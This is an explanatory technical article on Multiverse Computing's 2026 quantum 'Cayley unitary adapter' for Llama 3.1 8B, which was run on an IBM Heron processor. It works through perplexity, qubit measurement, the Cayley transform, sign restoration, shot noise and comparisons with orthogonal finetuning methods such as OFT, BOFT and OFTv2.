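# Multiverse Computing's quantum adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on an IBM quantum computer

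## The announcement and the ideas needed to follow it

In May 2026 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing reported that it had added a small trained component, called a quantum adapter, to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that Meta offers for download. It said it had computed the adapter on an IBM quantum computer while the model generated text. The company calls the component a Cayley unitary adapter (CUA), after the nineteenth-century mathematician Arthur Cayley, whose method for constructing rotations it uses. The adapter has 6,144 adjustable numbers, compared with about eight billion in the model itself. Adding it reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 1.4% on a standard test.

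The company wants to save memory. An ordinary computer has to store every adjustable number of a language model, and the largest models now have trillions of them. A quantum computer represents information differently, and the company hopes that quantum components could one day improve a model using far fewer stored numbers.

### Who reported what, and when

On 7 May 2026, Borja Aizpurua, S. Singh, A. Kshetrimayum, S. S. Jahromi and Román Orús, all of Multiverse Computing, posted the paper *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters*. Four days later the company published a short summary, *Talking to a Quantum Computer* (2026), which presents the work as a first and as proof that combining a language model with a quantum computer is feasible. The summary disclaims any "quantum computational advantage", meaning a task that a quantum computer does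 better than any ordinary one could. It first describes a quantum circuit replacing part of the model, but later describes the company adding an adapter. The second description is correct, since all of Meta's original numbers stay in place.

Live Science brought the story to a wider public on 25 May with *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer*. The headline is wrong about the training, which took place on ordinary computers, as the article itself explains. Aizpurua Altuna, the paper's first author, wrote in the June 2026 workshop slides *Towards Intelligent Quantum Computers*, "The circuit is trained classically, only inference on quantum." Inference means running a model after it has been trained.

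Multiverse Computing started in San Sebastián in 2019 with quantum computing for finance, but its main business today is shrinking other companies' language models. The company says its tool CompactifAI can cut a model's size by up to 95% with little loss of accuracy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Multiverse Computing targets a $570m Series C at a $1.7bn valuation*). CompactifAI uses mathematics from quantum physics but runs on ordinary computers, so the May experiment, which used a quantum processor, departed from the company's usual work.

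### The language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and in English a token averages just under four characters, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

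The model turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers and passes that list through 32 layers, each of which alters it a little. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers set during training. The numbers in these tables are the model's parameters. Llama 3.1 8B has 8.03 billion of them, hence the "8B" in its name.

The adapter sits next to one particular matrix, so it helps to know what that matrix does. In each layer an attention step lets tokens exchange information. The layer multiplies each token's list by three matrices and gets three new lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the comparison yields a set of weights that say how much each token matters to this one. Then it adds up the values in those proportions. If $x_j$ is the list for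 token $j$ and $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ places on token $j$, then

$$v_j = W_V\,x_j, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The value projection matrix $W_V$ produces the content that passes between tokens, while the queries and keys determine the attention weights, which set how much of that content passes from one token to another. An adapter in front of $W_V$ therefore changes the content passed within that layer but not the layer's attention weights.

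In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the value projection is a matrix of about 4.2 million parameters that turns 4,096 numbers into 1,024. The output is smaller because Meta economized on keys and values. Attention runs in 32 parallel copies, or heads, of 128 numbers each, but the heads share eight sets of keys and values, and 8 × 128 is 1,024. The quantum adapter sits in front of this matrix in one of the model's 32 layers.

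Meta released the model on 23 July 2024, along with versions of 70 and 405 billion parameters, according to its model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*. Multiverse Computing used the "Instruct" version, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download and modify the parameters, and an experiment of this kind requires that access.

Llama 3.1 8B is popular, but it is small and old by the standards of 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), which also has downloadable parameters, has 2.8 trillion of them, about 350 times as many. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Its *Llama 3.1-8B* page lists a score of 111 and a rank of 197th among 237 models, while the leading models score around 170. The company uses "production-scale" to mean a model that people actually put to use, not one at the frontier.

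### Frozen weights, adapters and LoRA

Training a language model means showing it a lot of text and making repeated small adjustments to its parameters to improve its predictions. Adjusting all eight billion parameters takes a lot of computing power, so a common shortcut is to freeze them, which keeps their values fixed, and train only a small added part called an adapter. The model still uses the frozen parameters in every calculation, and training adjusts the adapter to work with them.

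The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA .$$

For the value projection above, $A$ would have $r$ rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ would have 1,024 rows and $r$ columns, where $r$ (the rank) is a small whole number that the user chooses. Each unit of rank adds 5,120 trainable parameters. With $r = 8$ the total is 40,960, about 1% of the number in the matrix itself. The smallest possible LoRA on this matrix, with $r = 1$, has 5,120 parameters, so the quantum adapter's 6,144 is near the low end of the range that ordinary adapters already cover.

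The quantum adapter rotates the list of numbers before it enters $W$, rather than adding anything to $W$. It rotates the numbers in small groups, and the trained parameters determine the rotations.

### Perplexity

Since a language model's output is a set of probabilities, there is a natural way to grade it: take a text that people wrote, and check how probable the model found each word when it had seen only the words before it. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. If the text has $N$ words and the model gave the $i$-th word the probability $p_i$, then

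$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

If a model gives the words in "the cat slept" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the natural logarithms of those probabilities are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08. Their average is −1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 is 4, so the model scores 4. A model choosing among four equally likely words at every step would get the same score. A second model that gave "slept" a probability of 1/4, and the other words the same probabilities as the first model did, would score about 3.2. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

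The test is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model predicts tokens, and a long word may consist of several. The scoring program adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities and divides by the number of words, so the perplexity is per word.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text written by others. A model can lower its perplexity by getting better at predicting commas or the stock phrases of encyclopedias, without answering any more questions correctly.

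### Qubits, gates and measurement

A bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has a state described by two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, whose squares add up to one. Two qubits have four possible readings (00, 01, 10 and 11), so they need four amplitudes. Each further qubit doubles the count, so $n$ qubits need $2^n$.

Most hopes for quantum computing rest on this doubling. An ordinary computer has to keep track of about a million billion amplitudes to simulate 50 qubits in full generality, but only four to simulate two qubits. The IBM chip in this experiment has 156 qubits, but the adapter uses them in separate pairs, each of which does its own small calculation.

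Amplitudes can be complex numbers, but real numbers, positive or negative, are enough for the lists that go into and come out of this adapter.

A gate is an operation that changes the amplitudes by multiplying the list of them by a matrix. The matrix must keep the sum of their squares at one, so a matrix of real numbers must be a rotation or a reflection. A circuit is a sequence of gates. The adapter uses rotations because two qubits can carry out a rotation of four numbers directly.

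Getting the numbers back out is harder, because amplitudes can't be read directly. Measuring two qubits destroys their state and gives one of the four readings at random, each with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. To estimate these probabilities, the machine has to run the same circuit many times and count how often each reading turns up. Each run, from preparation to measurement, is called a shot.

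A small example shows that this procedure preserves the sizes of the numbers, approximately, but loses their signs. The squares of the numbers in the list (3, −1, 1, 5) add up to 36, so the list has length 6. Dividing each number by 6 gives amplitudes of 0.5, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.83, and loading the list in this form is called amplitude encoding. If the state is then measured immediately, with no gate in between, the four readings should appear about 2,048, 228, 228 and 5,689 times in 8,192 shots, the number the researchers used. Dividing each count by 8,192, taking the square root and multiplying by 6 gives back roughly 3, 1, 1 and 5, without the minus sign. Chance variation would typically cause an error of around 1% in the first number.

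The minus sign has gone. Squaring turns −0.17 and 0.17 into the same probability, so no number of shots will tell them apart.

Quantum gates act on the signs of amplitudes as well as their sizes, and the signs are lost only at the final measurement. For example, a qubit with amplitudes (0.71, 0.71) and another with (0.71, −0.71) both give 0 half the time if measured straight away. But if both are first rotated by 45 degrees in the right direction, the first always gives 0 and the second always gives 1. Losing the signs is a serious problem for a language model because the numbers passed between its layers are negative about as often as they are positive. The researchers address this with sign restoration, in which an ordinary computer records the signs of the numbers going in and attaches them to the numbers coming out.

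### From prompt to answer

An ordinary computer does all the training before the quantum processor is used. Training fixes the adapter's 6,144 parameters, which define 1,024 separate rotations, called blocks, of four numbers each. When someone types a question, the system handles each token as follows.

1. An ordinary computer runs the model's frozen layers, up to the value projection that has the adapter in front of it. At this point the token is a list of 4,096 numbers.
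2. The same computer cuts the list into 1,024 groups of four. For each group it stores the length and the four signs, and scales the group to length one.
3. The quantum processor, an IBM machine in San Sebastián with the name ibm_basquecountry, takes over. For every group it loads the four numbers into two qubits, applies the gate for that block and measures, 8,192 times.
4. The ordinary computer turns the counts back into numbers, restores the signs and the lengths, and joins the groups into a list of 4,096 again.
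5. It multiplies this list by the frozen value projection, finishes the layer, runs the layers that remain and arrives at the probabilities for the next token.

The cycle repeats for each new token, and the quantum processor has to run every time. The rest of the model, including the other matrices in the same layer, runs on conventional chips.

Step 3 doesn't require a quantum computer. Each block involves only four amplitudes, so an ordinary computer can get the same result by multiplying them by a four-by-four matrix, and it can add simulated noise to mimic the real device. The researchers used this kind of classical simulation to score perplexity because running a text as long as WikiText through the quantum processor would have cost too much.

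## How the adapter changes a layer of the model

The adapter sits in front of the value projection $W_V$ in the 7th attention layer. It splits a token's list $x$ into 1,024 groups of four consecutive numbers (numbers 1 to 4, numbers 5 to 8, and so on) and rotates each group with its own 4 × 4 matrix.

Together the small matrices form one large matrix, with the small ones along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else:

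$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} Q_1 & & & \\ & Q_2 & & \\ & & \ddots & \\ & & & Q_{1024} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Mathematicians call this shape block-diagonal. Only 16,384 of the large matrix's roughly 16.8 million entries, or 0.1%, can be nonzero. Every token goes through the same 1,024 rotations.

### Six free numbers per block

A rotation keeps lengths the same, so its matrix $Q$ satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$. Here $Q^\top$ is $Q$ with its rows and columns swapped, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged. Matrices that satisfy this equation are called orthogonal, and they are either rotations, with determinant +1, or reflections, with determinant −1.

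The requirement makes training awkward. If it adjusted the 16 entries of a rotation matrix independently, the matrix would soon stretch the list as well as turn it, which no quantum gate can do. The way out is to train other numbers, which may take any values, and compute the rotation from them. Cayley's formula, which dates from 1846, does this. It starts from a skew-symmetric matrix $K$, meaning one whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal ($K^\top = -K$):

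$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & k_{12} & k_{13} & k_{14} \\ -k_{12} & 0 & k_{23} & k_{24} \\ -k_{13} & -k_{23} & 0 & k_{34} \\ -k_{14} & -k_{24} & -k_{34} & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \left(I - \tfrac12 K\right)\left(I + \tfrac12 K\right)^{-1}.$$

The second formula is the Cayley transform. The diagonal of $K$ has to be zero, and the six entries above it determine the six below, so each block has six trainable parameters, one for each pair of coordinates. The adapter has 1,024 blocks, for a total of 6,144 parameters. A single rotation of all 4,096 numbers would need about 8.4 million parameters, twice as many as the value projection has.

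It takes only a few lines to show that the formula always gives a rotation. *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026) contains the argument with the same factor of one half. Write $H = \tfrac12 K$, so that $H^\top = -H$. The formula uses the inverse of $I + H$, so this inverse has to exist. For any non-zero list $z$, skew-symmetry makes $z^\top H z$ equal to zero, and therefore

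$$\lVert (I+H)z \rVert^2 = \lVert z \rVert^2 + \lVert Hz \rVert^2 > 0 .$$

So $I + H$ never turns a non-zero list into zero, which means that it has an inverse. Transposing $Q$ replaces $H$ with $-H$ and reverses the order of the factors, which gives

$$Q^\top Q = (I-H)^{-1}(I+H)(I-H)(I+H)^{-1} = I .$$

The two middle factors commute because they contain only $I$ and $H$, so everything cancels. $Q$ also can't be a reflection. As $K$ shrinks gradually to zero, $Q$ changes smoothly into $I$, which has determinant +1. The determinant of an orthogonal matrix is either −1 or +1 and can't jump between them during a smooth change, so the determinant of $Q$ must be +1 as well.

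Setting $K$ to zero gives an adapter that does nothing, so training can start from the unaltered model and change it gradually. *LoCO* (Nguyen, Choi and Tong, 2026) recommends the Cayley transform because finetuning usually calls for small rotations and the formula behaves smoothly near the identity. An alternative, the matrix exponential, can produce every rotation but takes more computing for large matrices. The Cayley transform cannot produce a rotation that contains a turn of exactly 180 degrees, which would require an infinitely large $K$. Multiverse's trained adapter is far from any such rotation. It scores 0.953 on the researchers' measure of how much of the identity remains in it, where 1 would mean no rotation.

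### A worked rotation

Take one block and set $k_{12} = 0.2$ and the other five parameters to zero. Only the first two rows and columns then differ from the identity, and in that corner the formula gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ -0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{1}{1.01}\begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & -0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.9802 & -0.1980 \\ 0.1980 & 0.9802 \end{pmatrix}.$$

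These entries are the cosine and sine of about 0.199 radians, or 11.4 degrees. A rotation like this, which acts in the plane of two coordinates and leaves the others unchanged, is called a Givens rotation. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2024) build whole adapters from Givens rotations in *Parameter Efficient Quasi-Orthogonal Fine-Tuning via Givens Rotation*.

For a single non-zero entry $k$, the angle is $2\arctan(k/2)$. Because of the factor of one half in the formula, a small $k$ is roughly equal to the angle in radians. A 90-degree turn would require $k = 2$.

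Let the four numbers entering the block be $x = (3, 1, -2, 1)$. The first becomes 0.9802 × 3 − 0.1980 × 1 ≈ 2.743 and the second 0.1980 × 3 + 0.9802 × 1 ≈ 1.574. The third and fourth don't change, so the rotated group is (2.743, 1.574, −2, 1). The rotation preserves the sum of the squares, which is 9 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 15 before and 7.52 + 2.48 + 4 + 1 = 15 after. In a trained block, all six parameters are usually nonzero, so each output is a mixture of all four inputs.

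### What separate groups rule out

Numbers 4 and 5 are next to each other in the list but belong to different groups, so neither can affect the other inside the adapter, whatever the values of the 6,144 parameters. The adapter also keeps each group's length the same, so it can't enlarge one group while shrinking another.

The value projection combines all 4,096 numbers afterwards, but its weights are frozen. Each column of the product $W_V Q$ is a mixture of four neighboring columns of $W_V$, so the adapter can only adjust how the layer uses small sets of inputs that happen to be adjacent.

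### Orthogonal finetuning

Other researchers had been using trained block-diagonal Cayley rotations on frozen models for about three years when Multiverse posted its paper. Qiu, Liu and colleagues introduced the method, called orthogonal finetuning (OFT), in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* (2023), for models that make images from text. They argue that the angles between neurons store much of what a model has learned, where a neuron is the list of weights that produces one output of a weight matrix. OFT therefore rotates all the neurons in a layer together, which preserves those angles.

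They tested the idea on a small network trained to reproduce pictures of flowers. The network reproduced the pictures almost perfectly when it used only the angles between neurons and inputs, but produced nothing useful when it used only magnitudes. In another test they dropped the requirement that the trained matrix be orthogonal, and the image generator no longer produced realistic pictures.

OFT uses the same mathematics as Multiverse's adapter. It builds a rotation $R = (I+S)(I-S)^{-1}$ from a skew-symmetric matrix $S$ and divides it into blocks. Applying $R$ to the neurons is equivalent to applying $R^\top$ to the input, and when $S = \tfrac12 K$, $R^\top$ equals Multiverse's $Q$. The 2023 formula for the number of parameters, $d(d/r - 1)/2$ for $d$ numbers in $r$ groups, gives 6,144 parameters for 4,096 numbers in 1,024 groups.

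OFT also had the problem of separate groups. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization*, objected that a number's position in the list has no meaning, so there is no good reason to mix number 4 with number 3 but not with number 5. Their version, BOFT, applies several rotations in a row, with different groups each time. With groups of four, one stage might mix numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next might mix 1, 2, 5 and 6, so that after two stages number 1 can affect every number up to number 8. Each further stage doubles that range. The pattern comes from the fast Fourier transform, where it is called a butterfly.

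A list of 4,096 numbers needs eleven such stages before every number can affect every other. With $m$ stages and blocks of size $b$, BOFT has $\tfrac12(b-1)dm$ parameters. That comes to 67,584 here, eleven times as many as Multiverse's adapter has.

It isn't clear how much the extra mixing helps. Liu and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B, an earlier Meta model, on mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. BOFT scored 50.6% and OFT 50.1%. When Nguyen and colleagues ran both methods on the same model, adapting only the query and value projections, OFT scored 49.35% and BOFT 45.58%. But their OFT blocks mixed 64 numbers at a time and their BOFT setting mixed only 16, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the butterfly.

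Ma and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies to blocks of any size. A new task may require slightly different angles between neurons, and a pure rotation can't change those angles. Their method lets lengths and angles change a little.

### Rotating the input

The original OFT multiplied the rotation into the weight matrix and then applied the result to the input. Because the rotation changes at every training step, the computer had to multiply two large matrices each time. In *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (2025), Qiu, Liu and colleagues developed OFTv2, which rotates the input first and then applies the frozen weights, as Multiverse's adapter does. This gives the same answer, but the computer only has to multiply a matrix by a list of numbers. Training ran up to ten times faster and used a third of the memory.

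OFTv2 also avoids computing the inverse in the Cayley transform by replacing $(I-S)^{-1}$ with the first few terms of the series $I + S + S^2 + \dots$, which is accurate while $S$ is small. The resulting matrix is only approximately a rotation, and this seems to reduce the model's accuracy somewhat. *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality* (2026) describes a variant that restores exact rotations when the error has grown too large. With the same number of parameters, this variant beat OFTv2 on all six language-understanding tasks tested. Multiverse doesn't need the approximation, since inverting a 4 × 4 matrix takes almost no time.

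Qiu and colleagues compared OFTv2 with LoRA on two sizes of Llama 2. They used blocks of 32 for OFTv2 and rank 16 for LoRA.

| Model | Method | Trained parameters | WikiText-2 perplexity | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | LoRA | 39.98 million | 6.63 | 33.81% |
| Llama 2 7B | OFTv2 | 17.65 million | 6.14 | 34.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | LoRA | 62.59 million | 5.23 | 45.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | OFTv2 | 27.62 million | 4.98 | 46.02% |

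OFTv2 did better than LoRA in all four comparisons with 44% as many parameters. But the margins on GSM8K were tiny, with a difference of one question out of 1,319 for the larger model. They grew to three to four percentage points when the researchers stored the frozen weights in a compressed 4-bit format.

With 4-bit weights, LoRA reached a perplexity of 5.74 on the 7B model, better than either method's score with the full 16-bit weights. Storing weights less precisely shouldn't improve a model's predictions, so the training settings probably explain part of the gap between the methods.

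These perplexities can't be compared with Multiverse's, because the OFTv2 team trained its adapters on WikiText-2 itself, going through the text ten times, whereas Multiverse trained on a broad mixture of web text. The OFTv2 runs also adapted all seven weight matrices in every layer, and for the 7B model they used nearly 2,900 times as many parameters as the quantum adapter. The OFTv2 results do suggest that rotations are a reasonable way to adapt a language model. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) has since reported experiments with the same kind of rotation on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Multiverse used, covering all 224 of these matrices, including every value projection.

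### The formulas side by side

In this table, $W$ is the frozen matrix and $x$ is the input. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and $\operatorname{sgn}(x)$ is the list of the signs of $x$'s entries.

| Method | Output of the adapted matrix | Form of the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | $Wx + BAx$ | none |
| OFT | $(WR^\top)\,x$ | block-diagonal |
| BOFT | $(WR^\top)\,x$ | several stages with different groups |
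| OFTv2 | $W(R^\top x)$ | block-diagonal, with an approximate inverse |
| Quantum adapter | $W\big(\lvert Qx\rvert \odot \operatorname{sgn}(x)\big)$ | block-diagonal, in blocks of four |

Multiverse's blocks hold four numbers each because two qubits have four amplitudes. Blocks in language-model work commonly hold 16 to 64. OFTv2, with its blocks of 32, would use 63,488 parameters on the same value projection, about ten times as many as Multiverse's adapter. Earlier work also used small blocks. Liao and Monz (2024), in *3-in-1*, rotate adjacent pairs of numbers after the weight matrix, with one trained angle per pair, which would take only 512 parameters here. Liu and colleagues used blocks of four and of two in image models, though in several stages.

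The more important difference is sign restoration, which gives each output the sign of the matching input. It changes nothing in the worked example because the rotation left all four signs as they were. But if the second number is 0.001 instead of 1, the rotation turns it into 0.595. If it is −0.001, the rotation gives 0.593, and sign restoration makes that −0.593. This tiny change in the input makes the output jump across zero, which multiplication by a fixed matrix can never do, so the adapter as a whole is nonlinear. It still preserves the length of each group but, unlike a true rotation, doesn't always preserve the angle between two inputs.

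After training, a user of OFT can compute $WR^\top$ once and store it in place of $W$. The new matrix is the same size as the old one, so the finished model needs no more memory and runs no more slowly than the original, as Qiu and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Multiverse's adapter has to remain a separate step that runs for every token, because no single matrix can replace both the adapter and the value projection. Multiverse says it aims to save memory, but an ordinary computer that applied the same kind of rotation and kept the true signs could merge the rotation into the weights and store no extra numbers.

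Multiverse's researchers cite Cayley's 1846 article and the original LoRA paper, but none of the work on orthogonal finetuning (OFT). A reader who knows only their paper could easily think the trained rotations are a new idea. Their experiments on a smaller model include rotations that keep their own signs, which is effectively OFT, though they don't call it that.

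## How the adapter runs on the IBM quantum computer

In *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters*, Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues (2026) run the adapter by repeating one procedure for every group of four numbers in every token.

### One group of four

Take the group (3, 1, −2, 1) again, with the block that turns its first two numbers by 11.4 degrees. Its length is √15, or about 3.873, and dividing each number by this length gives the amplitudes of a two-qubit state:

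$$|\psi\rangle = 0.775\,|00\rangle + 0.258\,|01\rangle - 0.516\,|10\rangle + 0.258\,|11\rangle .$$

Here $|01\rangle$ stands for the state that always gives the reading 01, and the others follow the same pattern.

The researchers load these amplitudes with an instruction in Qiskit, IBM's programming toolkit for quantum computers. According to IBM's *Initialize*, the instruction resets the qubits and then prepares the requested state. The gates that prepare the state depend on the four numbers, so each group of each token needs its own loading circuit. The rotation that follows is the same for all tokens.

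After the rotation the processor measures both qubits, and it runs the whole sequence 8,192 times. If $c_k$ is the count for reading $k$ and $N$ is the number of shots, the ordinary computer reconstructs the output as

$$\hat y_k = \operatorname{sgn}(x_k)\,\lVert x\rVert\,\sqrt{\frac{c_k}{N}} .$$

Here $\lVert x\rVert$ is the group's length and $\operatorname{sgn}(x_k)$ is the sign of the matching input. For the example group, the average outcome on a machine without errors would be:

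| Reading | Amplitude after loading | Amplitude after rotation | Probability | Expected count | Recovered number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.775 | 0.708 | 0.501 | 4,108 | 2.743 |
| 01 | 0.258 | 0.406 | 0.165 | 1,353 | 1.574 |
| 10 | −0.516 | −0.516 | 0.267 | 2,185 | −2.000 |
| 11 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.067 | 546 | 1.000 |

The last column matches the result of multiplying the four numbers by the matrix directly.

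The researchers give Qiskit the transpose $Q^\top$ instead of $Q$, which they attribute to how Qiskit reads matrices. Transposing a rotation reverses it, so the transpose is correct only if the trained model multiplies each group as a row, $xQ$. Language-model code usually does this. The example here follows the main formula in their paper and applies $Q$ itself.

### From rotation to gates

The chip can't perform an arbitrary 4 × 4 rotation as a single operation, so a compiler translates each circuit into a sequence of gates from the chip's small built-in set. For one group, the compiled circuit contains 12 SX gates, nine RZ gates and three CZ gates, arranged in 19 successive steps.

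An SX gate performs half of a flip between 0 and 1. An RZ gate changes an amplitude's phase, the equivalent of a sign for complex numbers. It takes no time because the control system just adjusts later pulses. A CZ gate, the only one of these that acts on two qubits, reverses the sign of the amplitude for 11.

Three CZ gates is about what one would expect. Loading the four numbers takes one, and rotating them takes at most two. *Optimal Quantum Circuits for General Two-Qubit Gates* proves that two CNOT gates and 12 one-qubit gates are enough for any rotation of four numbers, and a CNOT is a CZ with extra one-qubit gates around it.

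In principle, the whole circuit could use a single CZ. It always starts from 00 and only has to reach one particular state, and one CZ is enough to prepare any state of two qubits. But to find this shorter circuit, the compiler would have to know the rotated numbers already, and those are what the circuit is meant to compute.

Kerenidis, Landman and Mathur had already designed quantum circuits for rotations inside neural networks in *Classical and Quantum Algorithms for Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2021). They gave every number its own qubit, so a valid reading has exactly one qubit at 1. The program can discard any reading with no 1s or several, because it must come from an error. Multiverse's encoding has no such check, because all four readings of two qubits are valid.

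The check requires many qubits and gates, though. For four numbers, the 2021 design needs four qubits and six rotation gates, each containing two CZ gates. Kerenidis and colleagues also considered the denser encoding that Multiverse later used, but warned that it could lead to circuits too deep for current machines. Long lists do have this problem, but Multiverse avoids it by splitting the list into groups of four.

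### Copying the signs

Copying the input signs goes wrong when the rotation carries a number across zero. Suppose the second number is −0.5 instead of 1, so that the group is (3, −0.5, −2, 1). The rotation turns the second number into

$$0.1980 \times 3 + 0.9802 \times (-0.5) \approx 0.104 .$$

The true result is positive, but sign restoration returns −0.104 because the input was negative. More shots would improve the estimate of the result's size but would not correct its sign.

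With this block and a first number of 3, the error occurs whenever the second number is between about −0.61 and 0. In general, the error can occur when a number is small compared with the others in its group, because a small contribution from a large neighbor can change its sign.

The size of the trained rotations gives a rough idea of how often this happens. The adapter's score of 0.953 on the identity measure corresponds to a typical rotation of about 18 degrees. If the numbers in a group were independent random draws with the same spread, a rotation of that size would change the sign of about one number in ten. Numbers inside a real language model aren't that regular, so the actual share could be quite different.

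Aizpurua and colleagues write that they chose this scheme because it worked in tests on SmolLM2, a small language model. They first compressed the model, then put adapters in nine layers. Without adapters, the compressed model had a perplexity of 35.31. With adapters, perplexity rose to 42.47 when they dropped the signs and made every output positive, but fell to 35.05 when they copied the input signs. Training the rotations with the sign step included lowered it to 34.86.

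Copying the signs works much better than dropping them because small rotations leave most signs unchanged. Including the copying step in training helps further, because training then adjusts the rotations to give good predictions with the copied signs. A copied sign that differs from the true one therefore doesn't necessarily make the predictions worse.

These tests show that copied signs are much better than none, but they don't include the same nine adapters with their true signs, so they don't measure how much worse the adapter performs with copied signs than with true ones.

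The researchers also simulated the measurement process with the signs dropped, estimating the sizes from random counts instead of using exact values. Perplexity was 41.49, slightly better than the 42.47 they got with exact values. This is odd, because random errors shouldn't improve predictions. Perhaps the errors happened to offset a little of the much larger damage from the missing signs.

A quantum computer can measure signs with an extra qubit, called the control, using a method from *A Quantum Interior Point Method for LPs and SDPs* (2018).

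1. An initial round of shots gives the sizes of the amplitudes.
2. The circuit then prepares an equal combination of two states. With the control at 0 the other qubits hold the real amplitudes, and with the control at 1 they hold a reference copy that has the same sizes but only positive signs.
3. A gate on the control mixes the two. Where the real amplitude is positive, they reinforce each other for control reading 0 and cancel for control reading 1. Where it is negative, the opposite happens.
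4. The processor measures all the qubits, and the control's reading gives the sign.

In the example with −0.5, the second number has a probability of only 0.00076, so about six of 8,192 shots would produce its reading. On a machine without errors, the control would read 0 every time, correctly indicating a positive number. The method would have required three qubits per group instead of two, a second round of shots and a more complicated loading circuit with more two-qubit gates.

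An ordinary computer could also work out the signs, since it has the four inputs and the matrix. But it would have to carry out the rotation to do so, which would make the quantum processor unnecessary.

### How many shots are enough

Even a perfect quantum processor would return slightly different numbers each time, because the counts vary by chance. The size of this error follows from basic statistics. If a reading has probability $p$, its frequency $f = c/N$ over $N$ shots has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The reconstruction takes the square root of $f$, and the slope of the square root at $p$ is $1/(2\sqrt p)$. Multiplying the two gives the typical error in the estimated amplitude:

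$$\sigma\!\left(\sqrt f\right) \approx \frac{1}{2\sqrt p}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{4N}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt N} .$$

For 8,192 shots the upper limit is 0.0055. Multiplying by the length of the example group, 3.873, gives typical errors of 0.015, 0.020, 0.018 and 0.021 for its four numbers. Because the errors are nearly the same size, they matter more for small numbers, amounting to about 0.6% of 2.743 but 2.1% of 1.

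The group's four squared errors add up to $3/(4N)$, since the probabilities add up to one. The typical error is therefore $\sqrt{3/(4N)}$ of the group's length, or just under 1% at 8,192 shots. The same percentage applies to the full list of 4,096 numbers. Halving the error takes four times as many shots.

The formula is an approximation, and it is inaccurate for readings that occur only a few times. *A Quantum Speed-Up for Approximating the Top Eigenvectors of a Matrix* (2024) gives bounds that hold for every value of $p$. The chance of overestimating an amplitude by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 N}$, and the chance of underestimating it by that much is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 N}$. With 8,192 shots, the probability of an error above 0.03 in any one amplitude is therefore less than one in a thousand.

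Aizpurua and colleagues simulated different numbers of shots to measure the effect on perplexity, using the compressed SmolLM2 with nine adapters and copied signs. This table shows their results beside the error that the formula predicts for a group.

| Shots | Typical error, as a share of the group's length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.7% | 35.83 |
| 2,048 | 1.9% | 35.22 |
| 4,096 | 1.4% | 35.14 |
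| 8,192 | 1.0% | 35.10 |
| 16,384 | 0.7% | 35.07 |
| exact values | 0 | 35.05 |

At 1,024 shots, chance errors leave the model with a score of 35.31, worse than without the adapters. At 8,192 shots, they worsen the score by only 0.05. From 2,048 shots onward, each doubling of the number of shots roughly halves the remaining gap to 35.05, as expected if the harm grows with the square of the error.

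The series supports the choice of 8,192 shots for this small model. Llama 3.1 8B has one adapter instead of nine, so chance errors can enter in fewer places. The real processor's gates and measurements also introduce errors, which more shots can't average away.

### The machine in San Sebastián

The processor, ibm_basquecountry, belongs to an IBM Quantum System Two at the IBM-Euskadi Quantum Computational Center. According to IBM (2025), the company and the Basque Government inaugurated the machine on 14 October 2025. It was the first System Two in Europe and the second outside the United States. The Basque Government backs the center as part of a regional plan for quantum technology, and artificial intelligence is one of the uses it hopes to develop.

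Before the machine opened, Multiverse had tested the method with SmolLM2 on another IBM processor, the 127-qubit ibm_strasbourg, in February and March 2025.

The chip in San Sebastián is a Heron r2, which IBM introduced in July 2024, according to IBM's *Processor types*. IBM released an improved Heron in July 2025 and a new family, Nighthawk, in December 2025. The Heron r2's qubits are superconducting circuits that hold their quantum states for roughly 200 microseconds. A group's circuit has to finish well within that time, which is easy with only 19 steps.

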